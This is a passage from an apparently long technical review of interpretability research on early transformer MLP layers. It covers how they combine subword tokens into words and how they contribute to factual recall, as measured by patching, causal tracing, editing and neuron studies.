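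llama-160m doesn't fit. It runs attention before the MLP, as GPT-2 does, but a linear first MLP nearly triples its perplexity. Mistral 7B, which is also sequential, points the same way. Salfati fitted linear maps to what whole blocks add to the residual stream and explained only 17% of the variance in its block 0, compared with 93% in the last block and about 95% in GPT-2's block 0. Those maps cover attention as well, and a map that sees a single position can't reproduce information from other positions, so the low figure for Mistral may say little about its MLP. Even without Mistral, llama-160m shows that a first MLP can depend heavily on its nonlinearity without parallel wiring.

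The type of nonlinear function doesn't explain the difference between GPT-2 and Pythia either, since both use GELU. Balogh's other suggestion, position encoding, fits all three families, because llama-160m and Pythia use rotary encoding and GPT-2 doesn't. But with only three families, many other differences, including training data, could fit just as well. A much stronger test would be to train two models that differ only in wiring, and another two that differ only in position encoding.

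These results therefore only partly support the claim that the first MLP has a special role. GPT-2 small depends on its first MLP, but a linear map can replace most of what it does. The nonlinear part of the first MLP matters much more in Pythia and llama-160m, although in the smaller Pythia models the nonlinear part of some later MLPs matters as much or more.

All these replacements were in fully trained models, so they don't show when during pretraining the first MLP comes to depend on its nonlinearity. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2024) tracked linearity through pretraining and found that it gradually fell in every model examined. But the paper averaged over layers and compared the whole residual stream before and after each block. Most of the stream passes through a block unchanged, which pushes the linearity scores close to 1 and can hide a strongly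 nonlinear MLP. Fitting linear maps to the first MLP at each of Pythia's checkpoints would show directly when this dependence develops.

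## How early MLPs build words from subword tokens

Tokenizers split many words into several tokens. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into " n", "ort", "he" and "astern". It uses two tokens for "Hawaii" and four for "hawaii". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) uses these examples to show that tokens can have little to do with the meaning of the word they form.

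A token-level transformation handles one subword token at a time, so something else has to combine the tokens into one representation of the word. Researchers call this detokenization, and it is the first of the four stages of inference that Lad and colleagues proposed. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a model can't finish combining a word's tokens before the last one. Pythia's first MLP can't take part because it runs in parallel with the first attention layer, but the first MLP in Llama or GPT-2 could. The most detailed evidence so far suggests that Llama 2 starts combining tokens in the second block.

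### Splitting words that are normally whole

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, artificially split words that the tokenizer keeps whole. For example, Llama 2 7B normally receives "poor" as one token, but it can also process " po" followed by "or". They computed the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last piece and the stream for the intact word, both taken after block 30, the second-to-last block. The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

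The measure tracks the model's behaviour well. The most likely next token was the same as for the intact word in 78% of cases among the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, but in only 24% among the lowest fifth. For example, when "advanced" is split as ad|vanced, the model's predictions include "technology" and are almost the same as after the intact word. When it is split as advance|d, they include "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

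Busigin and Pinter then formed two sets of more than 6,000 pairs of splits. The splits in each pair differ in only one piece, and one succeeds while the other fails. In the first set, the two splits share the last piece, as in po|or (similarity 0.91) and err|or (0.48). The embedding of "or" is the same in both runs, so any difference at that position must come from the first piece, through attention. In the second set, the splits share the first piece, as in fo|lder (0.94) and fo|od (0.51). Attention can draw on nearly the same information in both runs, so the difference must come from the last piece and how the model processes it.

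For each pair, they used activation patching to copy one component's output at the last piece from the successful split into the failed one, then measured how similar the result was to the successful split's word. For po|or and err|or, they checked whether the patched run on "error" resembled "poor". The average similarity was about 0.43 without a patch and 0.95 in the successful runs, so a patch that raised it to 0.95 would close 100% of the gap.

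### Attention and the MLP in block 1

In pairs that shared the last piece, patching the attention output of block 1 closed 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single component. In pairs that shared the first piece, the same patch closed only 1%, because the attention outputs in the two runs were already almost identical. Patching the output of block 1's MLP closed 53% of the gap in these pairs. The two 53% figures come from different sets of pairs, so they aren't shares of a single total.

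The attention patch also raised the share of cases in which the model's top prediction matched the one it made for the intact word, from 3.5% to 27.6%. Among successful splits, the share was 60.4%. Pasting in the attention output from an unrelated word gave only 3.9%. The effect is much larger for pieces of words than for ordinary neighbouring words. In pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", patching block 1's attention closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

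Three attention heads account for most of the effect. The vectors they write have an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the intact word, so attention doesn't assemble the word itself. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention sends a weak signal identifying the first piece, and that the MLP combines this signal with the last piece.

The evidence is stronger for attention's role than for the MLP's. The MLP's output at "lder" contains information about "lder" whether or not the MLP has combined it with "fo", so the patch may mainly transfer the identity of the last piece. An MLP output from an unrelated word closed only 12% of the gap, which rules out a generic effect. A more specific control would be the output from a word like ho|lder, which has the same last piece but a different first one. When the last piece is shared, patching a single MLP still closes up to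 28% of the gap, so the MLPs' outputs depend on the first piece. But an MLP that only passed on attention's signal could also produce this result.

### The token-level step in block 0

Setting the output of block 1's MLP to zero at the last piece lowered the average similarity from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop for any MLP. Removing the output of block 0's MLP lowered it by a similar amount, while removals beyond block 3 left it above 0.93. A failed split has a similarity of 0.43, so even the largest drop covers only about a third of the gap between 0.95 and 0.43. Part of that drop may also be spoofing caused by the zeros.

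Word building therefore depends on block 0's MLP, but the pieces begin to join in block 1 (the second block, since Busigin and Pinter also count from zero). When two words shared their last piece, as "poor" and "error" share "or", patching components before block 1 had no effect. Llama's wiring lets the first MLP use information about " po" or " err" when it processes "or", but its output apparently contains nothing that helps tell the two words apart. Later blocks seem to need only the processing of "or" by itself from this MLP. This is good evidence that the first MLP can act as a token-level transformation even in a sequential model, although the experiment used isolated words and a longer context might change the result.

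Researchers can also study the change that block 0 makes with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that reconstructs a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers interpret each feature from the tokens that activate it most strongly. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted single-token features, which respond to one vocabulary item and its close variants. One such feature in GPT-2 small responds to "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular". A feature qualified if its second-strongest activation was at least 30% weaker than its strongest, at least 60% of its top 20 activations were for the same word, and the token was a complete word.

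GPT-2 small had 364 such features, 331 of them (91%) in layer 0 and 17 in layer 1. Cho and colleagues also compared all the features in neighbouring layers, not just these. They found that 86.8% of layer 0 features had no close match in layer 1, while only 16.0% of layer 1 features had no close match in layer 2.

These autoencoders, which Joseph Bloom released in 2024, read the residual stream at the input of each block, so layer 0 is the token embedding plus the position vector, before any attention or MLP layer has run. Single-token features are expected there, so the 91% is weak evidence about the first MLP. The 86.8% is more informative because only block 0 lies between the two layers. It fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 small works just as well when the raw embedding is subtracted after the first MLP. But the change includes the effect of block 0's attention, and the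 single-token features kept their directions better than the rest.

Gemma 2 2B seems to show the same break, with no close match for 82.8% of layer 0 features. However, its autoencoders take the residual stream after each block as input, so this change happens across block 1. Its single-token features are also spread over many layers, with at most 6% in any one layer, although Cho and colleagues used a different method to detect them. The concentration in layer 0 is therefore a result about GPT-2 and its autoencoders, not language models in general.

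### Twelve models and their position encodings

The results for individual components are from Llama 2 7B. Busigin and Pinter ran coarser tests on eleven other models. In one of these tests, they patched the whole residual stream at the last piece after each block. The table shows how much of the gap this patching closed after block 1, and the first block after which it closed at least 80%.

| Model | Position encoding | Number of blocks | Gap closed after block 1 | Block reaching 80%, two pieces | Block reaching 80%, four pieces |
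|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 28 | 82.8% | 1 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | Rotary | 24 | 74.0% | 3 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Rotary | 32 | 62.2% | 3 | 6 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 32 | 60.5% | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia 1B | Rotary | 16 | 59.9% | 3 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Rotary | 26 | 51.9% | 2 | 5 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 51.0% | 5 | 17 |
| OPT 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 25.8% | 7 | 11 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned | 32 | 15.7% | 10 | 14 |
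| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 4.0% | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | Learned | 36 | 2.3% | 7 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 2.3% | 7 | 17 |

In every model, attention carried information from a word's first piece to its last, and successful word building then depended on MLPs in the same blocks or slightly later ones. The depth differed with the position encoding. Models with rotary encoding needed only the first few blocks, while models that add a learned vector for each position needed more. BLOOM, which uses ALiBi to lower attention scores in proportion to distance, fell in between for words split into two pieces.

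Busigin and Pinter suggest that rotary encoding lets an attention head select the previous position directly, while a model with learned position vectors must first compute which position that is. They haven't tested this. The closest comparison in the table is between GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which share a tokenizer, a training corpus and an activation function. After block 1, GPT-J closes 82.8% of the gap and GPT-Neo closes 4.0%. However, the two models also differ in size, and only GPT-J uses parallel blocks. Parallel blocks can't explain the whole pattern, because Llama 2 and Gemma 2 use sequential blocks and still build words early.

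Llama 2 seems to complete both steps within block 1. GPT-J and Pythia can't, because their attention and MLP run in parallel within each block, so the MLP doesn't receive the output of that block's attention. If attention must act before the MLP, the two steps must happen in different blocks in these models, for example attention in block 0 and the MLP in block 1.

GPT-2's slow start is also surprising in light of an earlier study. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, analysed the first attention layer of GPT-2 small without running any text. The input at position i is a token embedding eᵢ plus a position vector pᵢ, so the score for attending from i to j expands into separate terms. Leaving out normalisation and biases, these are

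(eᵢ + pᵢ) W (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ = eᵢWeⱼᵀ + pᵢWpⱼᵀ + eᵢWpⱼᵀ + pᵢWeⱼᵀ

where W combines a head's query and key matrices. The first term depends only on the two tokens, so one can compute it for every pair in the vocabulary. When the current token is "iens", head 7 gives its highest score out of 50,257 tokens to " sap" and its second highest to "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this head's scores picked out the tokens that most often come before a given token with an average of 0.88. The terms for position favour nearby tokens, so GPT-2 learned this preference even though its position encoding doesn't build it in.

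Block 0 of GPT-2 small can therefore link the pieces of a word, but larger GPT-2 models have closed almost none of the gap after block 1. Attending to the right piece is only part of building a word, and Kamoda and colleagues did not analyse the MLP. Head 7 also links "Jackson" to "Peter" and "Michael", so it may respond to tokens that often occur together, whether or not they form a word.

Words split into more pieces need more blocks, but the increase is uneven. In Llama 2, two-piece words reach the 80% point at block 2, three-piece words at block 5, and six-piece words at block 6. The middle pieces help pass information along. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the vectors at all the middle pieces with those from the failed run, similarity fell by up to 9% for three-piece words and 21% for five-piece words.

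### Retrieval or composition

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) had already proposed in *From Tokens to Words* that attention gathers a word's pieces and the MLPs then retrieve the word from an "inner lexicon". Busigin and Pinter agree that attention gathers the pieces but argue that the MLP composes the word through a continuous transformation.

Kaplan and colleagues split single-token words into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They then checked whether the residual stream at the last piece was closer to the embedding of the original word than to any other embedding. In Llama 2 7B, the share of words for which this was true peaked at over 80% around layer 15. For words with typos, it peaked at about 40%. The correct word tended to appear in an MLP's output a few layers before it appeared in the residual stream, which suggests that the MLPs added it to the stream.

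For words with a suffix, such as eat|ing, removing the MLP outputs that matched the whole word lowered the match rate from 85% to 18%, although it affected only about 5% of layers for each word. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little or no effect. The drop is partly built into the method, because removing vectors that point towards a word's embedding makes the residual stream less similar to that embedding.

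A second test avoids this problem by measuring the model's answers. When country names were split in two, Llama 2 gave the right capital 88% of the time. Random removals lowered this to 74%, while removing the MLP outputs that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%. Those outputs therefore matter for later computation.

Busigin and Pinter base their case against retrieval on a scaling experiment. They multiplied the output of block 1's MLP by a factor between 0 and 4. Similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at 1, then declined. They argue that a discrete lookup would have produced a threshold or a step.

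That conclusion doesn't follow from the experiment, because scaling the output changes how much of a fixed vector enters the stream. If the MLP had looked up a stored vector for "poor", adding half of that vector would also move the stream part of the way. Averaging over many words would also hide thresholds that occur at different factors for different words. A better test would be to change the MLP's input gradually, from the attention output for " err" to the one for " po", and check whether the MLP's output jumps.

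Retrieval from an MLP doesn't have to be discrete either. Without its biases, the basic MLP is a sum over neurons:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Here kᵢ is a row of W₁ and vᵢ is a column of W₂. Each neuron adds its value vᵢ in an amount that depends on how well the input matches its key kᵢ. Researchers who describe MLPs as key-value memories are referring to this sum, which can vary smoothly. Kaplan and colleagues also describe their lexicon as "soft", meaning that it combines several vectors to represent a word and can store the same word in more than one layer. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the process is specific to each word.

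In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on small groups of MLP neurons in Pythia. They found that many early neurons respond to a large variety of unrelated token sequences, and it takes a combination of neurons to identify a compound such as "social security". This is an example of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. If early MLPs do store words, each word is spread over neurons that also help to store others.

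Feucht and colleagues point out that the meaning of "patrolling" can't be worked out from "pat" and "rolling", so the model must have stored the connection somewhere. But a stored list of token sequences can't explain everything. The tokenizer normally keeps "cats" whole, so the model will rarely have seen the split ca|ts during training, yet Kaplan and colleagues could match 93.2% of such artificially split words to the original in at least one layer. The model probably uses general knowledge of how tokens are spelled to get from the pieces to the word, and stored knowledge to get from the word to its meaning.

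Another experiment by Kaplan and colleagues suggests that combining pieces and recognising known words could happen at different depths. They shuffled the pieces of real words to make nonwords, then trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart from Llama 2's residual stream at the last piece. Accuracy was near chance in the first few layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% in layer 13. At the second-to-last piece, where the word is still incomplete, accuracy reached only 61%. A general rule for combining pieces would apply to nonwords too, so there is no obvious reason it would separate them from words. Block 1 may therefore begin to combine whatever pieces it receives, while later MLPs do more to recognise known words.

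### Words that form and words that don't

Once the word has formed, its individual tokens also become harder to decode. Feucht and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify nearby tokens from the residual stream of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the last token of a word or name, the classifiers' accuracy for both the current token and the previous ones dropped sharply in early layers. They called this drop "erasure" and did not see it at other tokens.

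Llama 2 can still recover a word's original tokens from the vector at its last token, even though a linear classifier may fail to find them. Kaplan and colleagues took this vector from words that the tokenizer naturally splits and inserted it as the input embedding in a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model reproduced all the original tokens in 64% of cases.

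This result also makes it harder to describe block 0 as translating vectors from one format to another. When a vector from several blocks into the model replaces a raw embedding, block 0 processes it well enough for the model to spell out the word. In Llama 2, the formats before and after block 0 must therefore have much in common. This may be less true of GPT-2 small, where few features survive block 0.

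For 22.6% of the naturally split words, no layer's vector worked. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the inner lexicon. Rarity could be one reason, since their word classifier mistook "Unitarianism" for a nonword, but the prompt may also fail for words that the model does represent. Feucht and colleagues tried to list Llama 2's implicit vocabulary from the erasure effect and recovered less than 2% of the multi-token words in their texts, so their results don't show how large the lexicon is. The split-word experiments don't show this either, because a word that the tokenizer always splits has no single-token version to use as a target. The evidence for the two-step account is therefore strongest for common words that the model normally receives whole, and weaker for the rare words, technical terms and names that most need detokenization.

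When a word fails to form, the model's predictions often seem to depend mainly on the last piece. After show|n, Llama 2's top prediction was "ights", as if "n" had begun the word "nights". This resembles a bigram prediction from "n" alone, as expected if the token-level step had worked but the joining had not. Whether a word forms is largely settled early. Busigin and Pinter found a single direction in the residual stream after block 2 that separates successful from failed splits with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance.

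The depth at which a word becomes a unit thus depends on the tokenizer as well as the word. A word with its own token can skip the joining. Kaplan and colleagues used this to shorten Llama 2's inputs. They turned the vectors of successfully built words into new vocabulary entries and trained two small matrices to adjust them, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This reduced the number of input tokens by 10.5% to 14.5% across three collections of text, while next-token prediction accuracy fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

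## Early MLPs in the recall of facts

To complete "George Brett plays the sport of" with "baseball", a model has to identify the person from the two words of his name and then retrieve a fact it learned about him. Several influential studies attribute this retrieval to "early" MLPs, but "early" can mean anything from the first few blocks to nearly the middle of the network. The first MLP might store some facts itself, or it might only prepare the tokens for later MLPs that do.

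### A two-token name in Pythia 2.8B

A team at Google DeepMind led by Neel Nanda traced this kind of recall in *Fact Finding* (2023). They studied Pythia 2.8B, using 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt began with an example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", to show that the answer should be a sport. The team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

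Pythia's first MLP receives only the current token, so its output at " Brett" is the same for George Brett as for anyone else called Brett, and its output at " George" is the same for every George. It never receives both names together, so it can't store a fact about George Brett. It could store a fact about Japan, whose name fits in one token, because the row for " Japan" in its lookup table could contain information about Tokyo. A distinctive surname could work the same way, and the team notes that an athlete's last token often already hints at the sport.

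The attention layers in blocks 0 and 1 bring the names together. For athletes with two-token names, the team could freeze the attention weights and mean-ablate the MLP in block 1 with only a modest loss of accuracy. Leaving out normalisation, the residual stream at the last name is then

u(last) + A₀ e(first) + A₁ u(first) + constant

where u(t) = e(t) + MLP₀(t)

Here e(t) is the embedding of token t, MLP₀(t) is the first MLP's output for that token, and A₀ and A₁ are the linear maps that the frozen attention layers apply. The first MLP contributes directly at the last name and through block 1's attention for the first name.

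Every term in this sum depends on one token only, which limits what a linear readout can get from it. Whatever score s such a readout computes, it must satisfy

s(George Brett) + s(Michael Jordan) = s(George Jordan) + s(Michael Brett)

A linear score for "famous athlete" cannot be high for both names on the left and low for both on the right, as it should be. The sum contains all the information needed to identify George Brett, but a nonlinear layer has to recognise the combination.

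In Pythia 2.8B, the MLPs in blocks 2 to 6 do most of the recall of which of three sports an athlete plays. An attention head in block 16 then reads the sport from the athlete's name. A linear readout derived from that head's weights and the unembedding matrix identified the sport for about 90% of the athletes by block 6 and for 98% just before block 16.

Mean-ablating all attention from block 2 onwards left only a stack of MLPs, which still reached 85% accuracy by block 6 and up to 94% by block 15. Also ablating the MLP in block 1 lowered these figures to 81% and 90%. Ablating the attention layer in either block 0 or block 1 made accuracy collapse. The lookup therefore needs attention in the first two blocks to gather the names, but hardly uses it after that.

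The first MLP's place in this circuit is therefore clear, but these ablations don't measure how much the circuit depends on it. For comparison, guessing among three sports would give an accuracy of one third. Selecting athletes by the model's answers may also have let in some lucky guesses, although the 50% threshold made this less likely.

In this model, the lookup begins at the name, whether or not a question about the sport follows. When the model received only a start-of-text token and a name, the readout could still find the sport with little loss of accuracy.

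### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

The athlete study examined a single relation in detail. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had earlier looked for the layers that recall facts of many kinds in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks. They developed causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses three runs:

1. The clean run processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saves all the activations.
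2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. The restored run repeats the corrupted one but pastes in some of the saved activations, to see how much of the probability returns.

Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector, the residual stream at the subject's last token, raised this probability most at layer 15, about a third of the way through the model. The gain there was 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss.

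Restoring the output of one MLP had a negligible effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring MLPs at a time. The effect peaked at 6.6 points for the group centred on layer 17 (layers 13 to 22). Restoring attention outputs at the same token recovered only 1.6 points. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

This method can't measure the first MLP separately, because any group that includes it also includes at least five others. It also tends to make the first few layers look unimportant for long names. Restoring an early vector at the last token of a name leaves the noise on the name's earlier tokens, so later attention layers still take in noisy information from them. The first MLP could therefore be essential at every token of the name without producing a peak.

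In another experiment, they restored the residual stream at one layer but fixed the outputs of later MLPs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring it in higher layers worked almost as well as before. The early vectors therefore help only because later MLPs process them. This is consistent with Pythia 2.8B, where the first layers supply a name and later MLPs supply the fact.

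Sometimes the decisive token comes before the last one. When GPT-2 XL recalled that Microsoft makes Windows Media Player, the important lookup happened at "Windows", and when it recalled the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the lookup happened at "Mitsubishi". These facts depend largely on one distinctive word, so they are better candidates for storage in the first MLP than facts about George Brett.

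Later studies have confirmed parts of this result. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) repeated the tracing for 100 entities and again found the strongest early effects in middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) found a higher tracing score for the first MLP than for the second, but in a toy model with only two layers. This result can't distinguish a special role for the first MLP from a general role for MLPs in the first half of a model.

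*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early MLPs matter most for recall in GPT-type models, while early attention layers matter more in Qwen-type models. Meng and colleagues had already seen a weaker version of this difference, with early attention at the last subject token having more influence in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2. They suggested that attention might store some of the facts, or that models with fewer layers have to combine the tokens of the subject's name more quickly.

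### Enrichment of the subject

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, found a larger role for the lower layers than Meng and colleagues had. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J using about 1,200 factual prompts for each model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple".

The attributes rate measures how much the model retrieves about the subject in general, not only the answer. Applying the logit lens to the residual stream at the subject's last token gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. The rate is the share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For Iron Man, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The rate rose through the layers to almost 50%.

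Some of this information is present before the first MLP runs. The best embedding among a subject's tokens had an average attributes rate of 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J. Averaging the embeddings of all the subject's tokens gave much lower rates, 4.1% and 11.5%. So one token of a name can carry some associations by itself, but averaging the embeddings doesn't produce the associations of the whole name.

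Geva and colleagues then set the outputs of ten consecutive MLP or attention layers to zero at the subject's last token. Zeroing early MLPs lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. In what they call subject enrichment, MLPs add many attributes to the subject's vector. Attention later extracts the one needed to complete the prompt.

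Blocking attention from the end of the prompt to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%, which supported the second step. For 68.2% of the prompts, the top token in attention's output at the end of the prompt was also the model's eventual answer in at least one layer. The answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was selecting it from many other associations.

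The 88% drop is strong evidence that early MLPs as a group contribute to the recall of facts, but not that the first MLP does. The experiment replaced the outputs of ten MLPs with zeros at the same time, and the zeros may have caused some spoofing. When the group includes the first MLP, some of the damage could come from losing the token's usual format rather than from losing facts.

A further experiment by Geva and colleagues separates these roles somewhat better. They fed later attention layers vectors from early in GPT-2 XL in place of the usual ones. Attention extracted the answer in 5% of cases when the positions outside the subject held raw embeddings, and in 59% when they held vectors from after the first block. These positions contain words like "is owned by", so the improvement can't come from storing facts about Beats Music there. It fits the idea of block 0 as an extended embedding.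 However, the experiment covers the whole block, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the MLP.

Using early vectors at the subject's own positions reduced extraction by up to 50%. Subjects therefore depend more than other words on processing in later blocks, so the first block is unlikely to complete the enrichment.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes layers 0 to 7 as mainly refining token embeddings and says they are less involved in retrieving facts. It cites Meng and colleagues and Geva and colleagues in support, but Geva and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the lower MLPs. The main lookup in Pythia 2.8B also falls entirely within layers 0 to 7. A boundary at layer 7 can't apply to all models, and even within one model, refining tokens and retrieving facts may overlap.

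### Edits that work in the wrong place

Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion by changing facts. Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of an MLP as a memory that links keys to values. The key k is the vector of neuron activations at the subject's last token. The value v is an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer, which the method finds by gradient descent. ROME then replaces the matrix W with

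W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where C records how keys vary in ordinary text and Λ is the vector that makes the new matrix return v for k. This changes the output for k while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, the model preferred the new answer after practically every edit, and for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. When asked about related subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Edits made around the 18th layer, within the range that tracing had identified, carried over best to rephrased prompts. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that the MLPs in that range store the facts.

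In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed that the agreement between tracing and editing does not hold for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work better at layers with larger tracing effects. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for editing this model, and close to zero at most other layers.

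The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers usually edited, including some in layers 1 to 3, yet editing the usual layers still changed those facts. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and found that tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance.

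Tracing measures where a vector carries information about the answer, while editing measures where a change can override that information. An edit in one layer can outweigh what several other layers contribute, so tracing can be useful even if it doesn't identify the best layer to edit.

The results of Hase and colleagues also show how misleading a successful edit of the first MLP could be. Edits in block 0, which they call layer 1, achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. But GPT-J uses parallel blocks, so its first MLP processes each token without information from the others, and its tokenizer splits "Needle" into " Need" and "le". To move the Space Needle to Paris, an edit in block 0 would have to change the MLP's output for "le", and the same change would apply to every "le" in any text. The main editing score wouldn't reflect this, because it is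 computed only on the original prompt.

The first MLP can therefore be an effective place to force a new answer without being where the model stored the old one.

### Neurons for particular people and places

Recent work has looked for facts at the level of single neurons. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven models for "entity cells", MLP neurons that respond consistently to one person, place or organisation. They varied the words before a name, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and ranked every neuron by

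(average activation)² / standard deviation of the activation

after standardising the activations against unrelated prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 blocks, the top neuron was in blocks 0 to 5 for 99% of 200 well-known entities.

Yona and colleagues say that the architecture doesn't impose this concentration, but their score is probably biased towards early layers. In those layers, the vector at a name contains little information about the words before it, so neuron activations there vary little from prompt to prompt, and a small standard deviation gives a high score. In a parallel block 0, the standard deviation would be zero, and any active neuron could score very highly.

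Their interventions are better evidence. For each entity, they reversed the sign of its neuron's activation and checked whether the model lost facts about that entity but not about others. With Barack Obama's neuron, in block 2, recall of facts about him fell to 12% of its original level, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 99.6%. Neurons for 131 of the 200 entities passed this kind of test.

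Nine people and places had their top neuron in block 0, and none of those neurons passed. Several of these names end in words that many other names share, such as "Brussels Capital Region" and "Confederate States of America", so their neurons may have been responding mainly to the last token. The neurons that passed were mostly in blocks 1 to 4, so these results don't support the idea that this model stores whole entities in its first MLP.

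The same problem may extend beyond block 0. "Japan" and "Empire of Japan" have the same top neuron, in block 1, and "Troy" and "Helen of Troy" share one, in block 2. But most misspellings of "Barack Obama" activate the same neuron as the correct spelling, and most translations of "Paris" activate the same neuron as "Paris", so some of these neurons seem to respond to more than a particular token.

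Yona and colleagues also replaced names in questions with "X", gave X an average entity vector and activated one entity's neurons. The right answer was then among the top five predictions for 63.3% of 109 questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. When the method worked, one neuron was nearly always enough. But they chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which inflates the success rate. The effects were also weaker in the other six models.

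A neuron can start the retrieval of a fact without storing the fact itself. The neuron for Obama in block 2 could identify the person, and later layers could then supply the spouse or birthplace. This would also reconcile the result with the finding that early attention matters more than MLPs in Qwen-type models, because attention has to gather the tokens of the name before an MLP neuron can respond to it.

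*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found this kind of dependence in a model that generates text by filling in masked tokens over several passes, not from left to right. The table shows how much of the model's recall returned when different parts of its processing of the subject were restored.

| Restored component | Recovery |
|---|---|
| MLP in block 0 | −0.015 |
| Attention in block 0 | 0.238 |
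| MLPs in blocks 1 to 8 | 0.781 |
| Attention in block 0 and MLPs in blocks 1 to 8 | 0.943 |

Restoring the first MLP alone recovered none of the effect, but restoring the next eight MLPs recovered most of it, and adding the first attention layer recovered more. No single MLP had an effect larger than about 0.03. Tracing ten layers at a time had also produced a second peak in layers 18 to 25, which disappeared when the researchers tested layers individually. Tracing in groups of ten can therefore suggest that recall happens in layers where it doesn't, which is a reason for caution about the exact layers reported in earlier tracing studies.

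These experiments support the view that the first MLP mainly prepares tokens and later MLPs mainly retrieve facts, though the roles overlap. The first MLP can add associations that belong to a single token, and later MLPs can use its output to recognise a whole name. This also helps explain why recall can work in only one direction, since a lookup that begins with the subject's tokens need not work in reverse. Meng and colleagues found that editing the fact "The Space Needle is in Seattle" in a model doesn't change its answer to a question that starts from Seattle.

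### Changing roles during pretraining

All of these studies used fully trained models. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed factual recall through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 blocks, each with 32 attention heads. They analysed 40 checkpoints from 20 billion to 838 billion training tokens, as well as the final model, which had seen 2.7 trillion.

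They tested 160 facts and traced each prediction back through the network, keeping only the connections whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They then classified every attention head and FFN by the tokens it helped to predict. General components contributed throughout the sentence, while entity components contributed mainly to subjects and answers. Relation-answer components contributed mainly to the answers for one type of fact, such as capitals, and fact-answer components mainly to the answer for one particular fact. If a component qualified for several roles, they assigned it the broadest one.

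For attention heads, the number in every role grew:

| Role of attention heads | Number at the start | Number at the end | Chance of keeping the role until the next checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 | 95% |
| Entity | 0 | 13 | 45% |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 | 72% |
| Fact-answer | 11 | 99 | 48% |
| Inactive | 911 | 601 | 96% |

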